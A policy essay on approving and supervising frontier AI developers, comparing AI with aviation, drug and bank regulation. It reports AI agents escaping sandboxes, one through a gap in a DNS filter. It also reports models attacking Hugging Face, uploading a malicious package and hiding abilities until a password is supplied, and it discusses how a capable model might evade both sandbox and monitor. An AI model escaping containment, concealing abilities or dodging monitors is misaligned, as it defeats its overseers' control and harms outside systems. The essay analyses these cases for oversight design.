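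Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model has learned about any particular subject. Removing a small amount of material about pathogens or cyberattacks might barely change how well a model predicts ordinary text, even if it made the model much safer. A sudden fall in perplexity would be a good reason to examine a new model closely, but someone would still have to test what it could do.

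## Approving an AI model before release

In the spring of 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the US Senate that they supported licensing for advanced AI. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published a more detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and cannot get it back once someone has copied the weights. They proposed safety standards and a duty to report to the government, and suggested licensing as one way to enforce the standards for the riskiest models.

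*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's models, wants an approval system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Hinton said on a podcast in October 2026 that a drug company has to do roughly a billion dollars' worth of work to convince that agency, and that AI companies should face at least as much, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He thinks developers should carry the burden of proof, but he does not want development to stop, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Only a handful of companies could afford that much, so copying the medicines system exactly would also protect them from new rivals.

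*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company has to test its product before taking the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. The regulator can insist on good tests because the company needs its permission. A drug company also wants approval for its next medicine, which gives it a reason not to mislead the regulator about this one. AI developers probably have the same incentive, because newer models soon overtake the ones they are selling and they would need approval for the replacements.

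### A type certificate for models

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes in detail how the FAA's method of approving aircraft could apply to AI. In its hypothetical system, a new federal agency would follow each model from the first plans until after release.

| Stage | What the developer does | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reports how much training compute it intends to use | Takes on projects above 10^26 operations |
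| Before training | Describes the model, predicts its abilities at several points in training, and sets out safety and security measures | Checks the predictions and authorises training |
| Training | Tests intermediate versions and plans the final experiments | Monitors training and writes the certification basis, the list of requirements for release |
| After training | Runs the experiments and argues that the results meet each requirement | Repeats some experiments, adds its own and decides |
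| After release | Reports incidents and keeps testing | Inspects, and can suspend or revoke the certificate |

Aircraft approval has no close equivalent of the predictions. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will score between 40% and 50% on a hacking test taken a third of the way through training, and the model scores 70%. The developer would have to revise its later predictions and might have to tighten security. If the unfinished model already matched the best existing models, the agency could order a pause. Developers would have some reason to predict honestly, since a high prediction would commit them to expensive security and a low one could interrupt training.

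The requirements would depend on who would use the model. A model meant only for the developer's own staff might face fewer rules about bias than a public chatbot. As with aircraft, the agency could add special conditions for novel features. For example, if tests during training suggested that a model would be able to browse the internet by itself, the developer might have to show that it follows websites' instructions to automated visitors.

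The final experiments should try to bring out the model's worst behaviour, using whatever tools customers will have. Officials would repeat a sample of these experiments without revealing in advance which ones. If the model failed, the developer could retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it for a narrower set of uses.

Writing the requirements while the model is still training should save months. But *Certified Safe* assumes that developers release a new generation every one or two years, and they now move much faster. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that by early October its head of safety systems was discussing the weaknesses of GPT-6.1 Astra. To keep up, an agency would have to reuse much of its earlier work, as the FAA does when a manufacturer amends an old certificate. That approach can miss a dangerous change, as it did with the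 737 MAX.

### What an aircraft regulator can take for granted

*Certified Safe* assesses 12 practical problems with its own scheme and rates five of them "deep". Two of these are writing a complete list of requirements for the certification basis and showing that a model meets them. Aviation regulators struggle with both, but they start from a much better position.

The FAA and manufacturers broadly agree on what counts as a failure. The rules for airliners contain thousands of detailed conditions, including that a flight attendant must be able to reach the cockpit if the pilots collapse. Drug regulators also know what most of the dangers are. For instance, many drugs strain the liver, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that researchers have established ways to measure the damage. For AI, they think it is hard to say what the harms are, let alone how likely they are.

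This describes AI risk as a whole well, but a regulator could start testing without a complete list of dangers. Loss of control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks come up in nearly every discussion of the worst cases. Testing for these three dangers would be worthwhile even if a fourth turned up later, as long as nobody treated the certificate as proof of safety.

An airliner also works within known limits. Its certificate covers a maximum weight, speed and altitude, and only trained pilots may fly it. But anyone can use a public chatbot for almost anything, and can connect it to software that did not exist when the developer tested it. It is also unclear what the regulated product would be. A medicine is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but one company may train an AI model, a second adapt it and a third build it into an app. *Certified Safe* proposes certifying only the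 model itself. This keeps certification manageable but leaves out the surrounding software, which can make a model considerably more capable.

Approving a model for one narrow use would restore some of these limits. A regulator could probably list most of the mistakes that matter in software that only summarises X-ray reports. This is another reason to prefer rules on how hospitals and banks use models, and to reserve approval of the model itself for dangers that do not depend on any one use.

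### From test results to later behaviour

Engineers can also predict much of an aircraft's behaviour from a limited number of tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientific regulation always needs a causal theory linking test results to the product's later performance. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, Newton's second law implies that it will also protect them at lower speeds, because the forces are smaller. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request determine a neural network's answer.

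Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with a list in which every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing that word would pass, but it might then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using the word. A longer list would rule out this shortcut but could leave others, and Stanovsky and colleagues think that no benchmark of any size can rule them all out. They would require human approval of a model's decisions in high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures in other uses.

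The contrast with cars is slightly overstated, because car safety tests can also miss dangers. In the 1990s, American airbags that met the crash-test standard killed some children and small adults in low-speed crashes. The tests had used dummies the size of an average man. Carmakers also strengthened the side of the car that a test covered and neglected the other side. A theory helps a regulator generalise from a test only to the extent that it includes everything that matters.

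Testers can also measure a model's failure rate without any theory, if their questions resemble the ones people ask. By the formula used earlier for aircraft, 30 million test conversations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in fewer than one in 10 million conversations. A developer could run that many tests, though no aircraft manufacturer could fly that many test flights. A model that passed might still fail 100 times a day if it held a billion conversations a day.

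Attackers pose a harder problem because they search for an unusual request that works and then share it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Drug approval is the best counterexample to Stanovsky and colleagues' argument. Regulators approve drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work, and Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have unexplained side effects. They answer that drug trials still rest on the best causal theory available, while deep learning has none. But much of the evidence from a trial is statistical, and it is useful because the patients in the trial resemble later patients. The comparison with drugs therefore holds fairly well for mistakes in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice. It holds poorly for deliberate misuse, because people who misuse a model look for ways to make it fail, and what they try may not resemble what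 was tested.

Approval can also come in stages. Drug companies try a new medicine on healthy volunteers, then on patients in larger trials, and often have to run more trials after it goes on sale. An AI developer could likewise ask permission to release a model to selected organisations first and to the public later. A staged release would probably reveal failures that happen once in a million conversations. But a disaster that takes only one skilled attacker might not happen until the last stage, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot return to an earlier stage.

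A safety case can sometimes avoid predicting a model's behaviour by arguing that the model is incapable of serious harm. If a model cannot help anyone plan a biological attack even after testers have trained it to try, the regulator does not need to know how it would answer every request. *Certified Safe* draws on 2024 work by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which lists inability first among four kinds of argument for an AI system's safety. The others, such as an argument that safeguards will contain a dangerous model, do require predicting what the model will do.

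The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the most convincing of these arguments, but only as long as it remains true. Testers might underestimate a model, since researchers have shown that a model can hide an ability until someone supplies a password. New tools can also make an old model more capable. Models also keep improving, and a developer whose model has found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities would struggle to argue that it lacks hacking ability.

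### How much risk to accept

Once a regulator has the test results, it still has to decide how much risk is too much. *Certified Safe* gives the example of commercial space launches, for which the FAA limits expected casualties to one per 10,000 launches. If a model could help cause an epidemic with a million victims, the same limit would allow at most a one in 10 billion chance of that happening. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for an AI model. British officials could derive a limit for Concorde from the accident record of earlier airliners, but AI has no record of disasters to use in this way.

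One proposed way to assess a safety case is to give each claim a probability and combine them. The combined probability falls quickly as claims are added. If a case depended on 100 independent claims, each 99.7% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be only about 74%. The method may be more useful for finding the weakest claim than for producing a reliable number.

Most attempts to set thresholds have therefore avoided probabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to say what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, with each company choosing its own level. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe,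 but it does not set a maximum acceptable probability for one.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung suggested in 2024 that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would create more risk than that, and base most decisions on tests for those abilities. Where that is too hard, a regulator could set a maximum level of risk and require developers to reduce the risk below it as far as is reasonably practicable. Thresholds for abilities seem the most workable approach for now, because outsiders can check them. But as long as developers set their own thresholds, they are deciding how much danger other people should accept, whereas in aviation the FAA makes that decision.

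### Early access and export controls in the United States

No American law requires AI models to be approved before release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes licensing, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release since 2024. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 called for a broader voluntary arrangement, in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release (Duque, *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, 2026). Trump had delayed an earlier version of the order because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

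The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order provided the basis for a workable system but should have made that system compulsory.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, issuing an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they worked for American companies. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some of the employees who had built the models were also foreign nationals.

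The reason for the directive is still in dispute. The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Other explanations are that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, or that the administration was continuing a quarrel over military use of Anthropic's models. The department allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on June 26, and lifted the controls on both models less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the reversal as part of a pattern.

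OpenAI was also affected. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company, under pressure from the administration, agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the framework covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models this meant and whether developers could still share them with other governments.

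Critics with very different politics call the result licensing. Lee (2026) does so in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, equates the directive with the mandatory clearance that the order had disclaimed. An analysis in Just Security argues instead that the order creates no licence, and that the president could not have created one without authority from an existing or new law.

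The legal point is correct about the order itself, but a company that watched Anthropic withdraw its two best models will probably want the government's agreement before its next release, whether or not any law requires it. Even so, this is not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because no published rule connects test results to the decision. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "almost vibes-based". An aircraft manufacturer that meets the requirements is entitled to its certificate, but an AI developer in the United States cannot find out what the requirements are.

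People draw opposite lessons from this. The James Madison Institute warns that whoever holds power will use any regulatory choke point as a political tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein, a law professor, doubts that Amodei had a "standardless export letter" in mind. Transformer criticises officials for acting after release and without agreed thresholds.

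The episode seems to be stronger evidence against unlimited discretion than against requiring approval. A law could make favouritism harder by requiring published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. But the decision would still require some judgement while nobody agrees on what the tests prove, so the institute's worry would still apply, though less strongly.

### Internal use and theft

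A rule that applies only at release does not cover unreleased models, so it would not have required approval for the ones that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in the summer of 2026. A developer can also gain a great deal by using a powerful model internally, for example to write software or do research, before seeking approval to release it.

Approval before release also leaves a gap if a model is stolen, because someone who stole its weights would not have to keep the safeguards the regulator required for the public version. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring developers to secure their data centres before training begins, with stronger protection for models they expect to be more capable. It cites RAND research that found even large investments in security might not keep out the best-resourced governments.

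Existing approval systems also cover products that are still being tested. Every drug under study in the United States needs official status as an investigational drug. The FAA issues experimental certificates for prototype aircraft and can limit where they fly and who is on board. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to get permission before their staff begin using a new model widely, and could restrict what the model connects to.

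Such a rule would be hard to enforce, and *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use as one of its five deep problems. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and from outside it may look like any other work in the data centre. Employees may be the best source of information. Volkswagen admitted its deception shortly after an employee defied instructions and told regulators about the software. *Certified Safe* recommends legal protection, and possibly rewards, for AI staff who report violations.

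## Supervising how AI developers work

The risks of model theft and secret internal use depend on how a developer runs its business, so a regulator may need to supervise the company as well as its models, as aviation authorities do with manufacturers. Europe, California and New York have passed laws that provide for a milder form of this supervision, and AI developers have voluntarily promised to do more.

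### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as organisations. They believe much of the danger comes from what developers do and how models are used together, rather than from the properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its monitoring. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on what else the company has connected to the model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a skilled agent with no knowledge of making pathogens is combined with a weak model that has that knowledge.

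One argument for supervising AI developers is that they resemble banks. The United States regulates medicines mostly one product at a time, because what a company does after a tablet leaves the factory seldom makes that tablet riskier. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky by running its business badly, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI developers keep changing their models after release and may use one model to build or monitor the next, so a fault can spread through the whole company.

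Regulators who supervise the company also don't have to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their existing models, so regulators who require a report for each new one have to decide which changes count. A company could instead report at regular intervals, and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that their law cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups. It also would not depend on what a company finds out about its models. A law triggered by the discovery of a dangerous ability would give companies a reason not to look for one.

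A company could try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that a sham split would be fairly obvious.

The more serious objection is that smaller companies may also produce dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer. They would invest heavily in making society more resilient. The problem has become more pressing since they wrote, because open-weight models are now close behind the best public ones, and the strongest open-weight model comes from a Chinese developer over which an American law on companies would have little hold. Entity-based regulation therefore looks useful for dealing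 with what happens inside the largest laboratories but poorly suited to preventing misuse of models that anyone can download.

### How detailed the duties should be

A law must also specify what the companies it covers have to do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Specific rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers met the principles, while the government urgently hired people who understood the technology. The requirements would become more specific as knowledge grew.

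Schuett and colleagues base this advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices even though their incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. An agency without the expertise to write a detailed rule may also struggle to tell whether a company has met a vague one. The FAA had this problem when it switched to performance standards for small aircraft. Starting with principles is probably still right for AI, but only if the regulator also hires people with that expertise.

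### The duties in Europe, California and New York

California and New York combine the two approaches by using training compute and revenue to decide which developers to cover, and then imposing duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could spend billions of dollars and still escape the duties that depend on revenue. A test based on research spending would cover it.

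| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, wherever they are based, if they supply the EU | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| What they must write | Technical documents and a risk assessment; the code of practice adds a safety framework and a report on each model | A public safety framework and a public report with each new frontier model | A public safety framework and similar reports |
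| When they must report incidents | Without undue delay; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | The code requires independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required, but the company must describe any it used | No compulsory audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
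| Position in early December 2026 | In force; the European Commission has been able to fine since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on January 1, 2027 |

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, much as an aircraft manufacturer can follow an industry standard that the FAA accepts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance by other means. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and send the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it.

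California requires less but makes more of it public. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. It must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries cover some of what a rule on releases would miss. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But it does not require any particular level of safety, so a developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it has complied.

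A company with $20 billion of revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for one violation in California. New York's legislature had voted for fines of $10 million and $30 million before the governor negotiated them down. At the present level, bad publicity probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

New York will supervise AI developers through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks. This arrangement fits the comparison with banking fairly well, though the office will start with much less experience with AI than the department has with lending.

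Governments have not delayed the main duties in Europe or California so far. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, but not its duties on general-purpose models. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only Congress or a court could override California's or New York's.

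### The White House accord

AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* describes its measures, including internal controls and outside analysts, as self-regulation in place of government rules. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

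The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before anyone has set the standards. This matters little if they spend that time learning how each company works. It matters more that a company can choose an undemanding auditor and that the accord carries no legal penalty. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets those auditors' duties and limits their other ties to the client.

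Some developers want binding rules as well as voluntary commitments. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to require frontier developers to secure their systems. OpenAI could comply with such rules more easily than a small rival could, so its request may be partly self-interested. Even so, it would be odd for a government to treat the request as a reason to leave everything voluntary.

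### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six evaluators have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, warned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

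OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing "cool off periods". Each evaluator works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

A review that METR published on October 20 shows how much an outsider can confirm with less access. It concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. Its eight supporting claims included that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also includes a review in which Claude,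 Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that document. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

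The METR team, as outsiders, could check whether the argument was coherent and reach a rough conclusion, but they could not confirm that the models were aligned or independently test the facts Anthropic had supplied. The reassurance is also temporary, because an argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable.

At that time Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it did not use it or redact anything. METR later had greater access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material, so its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in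 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could disagree with Anthropic in public. METR accepted that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges would expect an accountant with such ties to stand aside. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Giving up the veto answers part of the complaint, but the rest still stands because Anthropic can end the arrangement.

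Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn secret, but they report to an agency that can order the bank to change. When Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, nobody with legal power over Anthropic is required to see what was removed. A government could fix this without publishing trade secrets by requiring developers to let evaluators send the unredacted evidence to a public agency.

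### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information. The agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It tried the search tool it had been given and then tried to contact search engines directly, without success. It then found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot.

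千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), citing OpenAI's account, reports that automated monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any other work in which those models used tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running.

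OpenAI had written a safety case for the training. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it, so OpenAI knew which part of its argument to repair.

It was still the second pause in about three months. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped during a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. An agent escaped again in September, although OpenAI considered that escape less serious.

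The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI did not resume the affected run, and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. The earlier training had already penalised the model for escaping, so the penalty alone had not been enough. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new procedures:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out.
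- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This may matter more than the 35-second limit for stopping. If an alarm took 15 minutes, as in September, and a person needed three more to see it, even an instant halt would save little time, and faster detection would save more.

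The law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the September escape. Most of California's reportable incidents involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition also centres on serious harm. OpenAI published its account anyway, but regulators would learn more if the law required developers to report such near misses and gave some protection to those that disclosed them promptly.

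The case also shows how a regulator could turn a principle into a rule. After two escapes from one company, it could reasonably replace a requirement for "appropriate containment" with a requirement that training environments have no connection to the live internet. The rule would need careful wording, since a ban on web traffic alone would not have closed the gap in September, when the agent used DNS.

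Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. It reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests during the summer and found three escapes, 千龙网 reports. They happened at an outside evaluator that had set up its network isolation incorrectly. Models reached real servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and two affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Outside evaluators can therefore add risk, so any rule on containment should cover them too.

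### Robinson's argument for layers of protection

Two days after the pause ended, news broke that David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer works as models become more capable. He wants leading AI laboratories to operate like the aviation or nuclear industry, with redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

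OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had partly conceded Robinson's point in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

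That is a fair description of alignment, which Robinson himself says the industry has failed even to define. But it is a weaker excuse for a gap in a network filter, because banks and armed forces have long kept computers off the internet without needing a theory of how neural networks work. Robinson seems right about the part of the system that failed in July and September.

His comparison has a limit, because aircraft parts can share a fault but do not search for a way past the backup, as an AI model might. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But a model skilled enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at avoiding notice. If such a model evaded the monitor half the time, both would fail once in 200 attempts, 50 times as often. Layered safeguards are still worth having for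 AI, provided someone tests them together against a model that is trying to get past them.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from nuclear power. He argues that one AI company's recklessness pushes the others to follow, and that a disaster would damage them all. American reactor owners were in a similar position after the accident at Three Mile Island, and in 1979 they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its experts knew the work, and owners disliked getting a poor rating in front of their peers.

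Self-regulation was not enough on its own, however. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner replaced its senior managers only after that. AI companies could copy the inspections fairly quickly, but the United States does not yet have a regulator with the same clear power to shut them down.

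### When the duties become paperwork

A developer could meet most of these duties by producing well-written documents and still end up like Boeing, whose production workers could not describe the company's safety management system. Readers of a developer's published documents can look for several signs of this problem.

The most telling sign of a working safety process is whether an assessment ever changes a decision. Constantin reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the beginning of October after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The September pause must also have been expensive. Both are good signs. If a company published 20 assessments in a row and none led to a delay, a restriction or an extra test, they would probably be describing decisions the company had already made.

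Claims should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The model cannot access the live internet" is a useful claim because it can be disproved, and one agent did disprove it. Almost no incident could disprove a promise of "robust safeguards".

The same fault may recur, as Boeing's missing removal records did. It is worrying that OpenAI's July and September escapes both involved isolation from the internet. Removing live access altogether is a more convincing response than closing one gap at a time, but another escape of the same kind would suggest that the reviews are not working.

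A developer may report few incidents because few occurred or because it did not look for them. Anthropic found its three escapes only by going back through 141,000 records. Regulators should therefore ask how a developer searches for incidents as well as how many it has found.

Regulators should also examine changes to a company's own limits. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. Updating a threshold can be a sensible response to better knowledge, but it can also hide an awkward result. Developers could remove much of the doubt by publishing how each model scores against both the old and new thresholds.

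Some checks require an inspector on site. The inspector could ask the engineers who start training runs what would make them stop one, or order a halt without warning and check whether the output ends within 35 seconds. California's law does not provide for such inspections. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model for its own tests, but it would learn little from them about what the engineers do when an alarm goes off.
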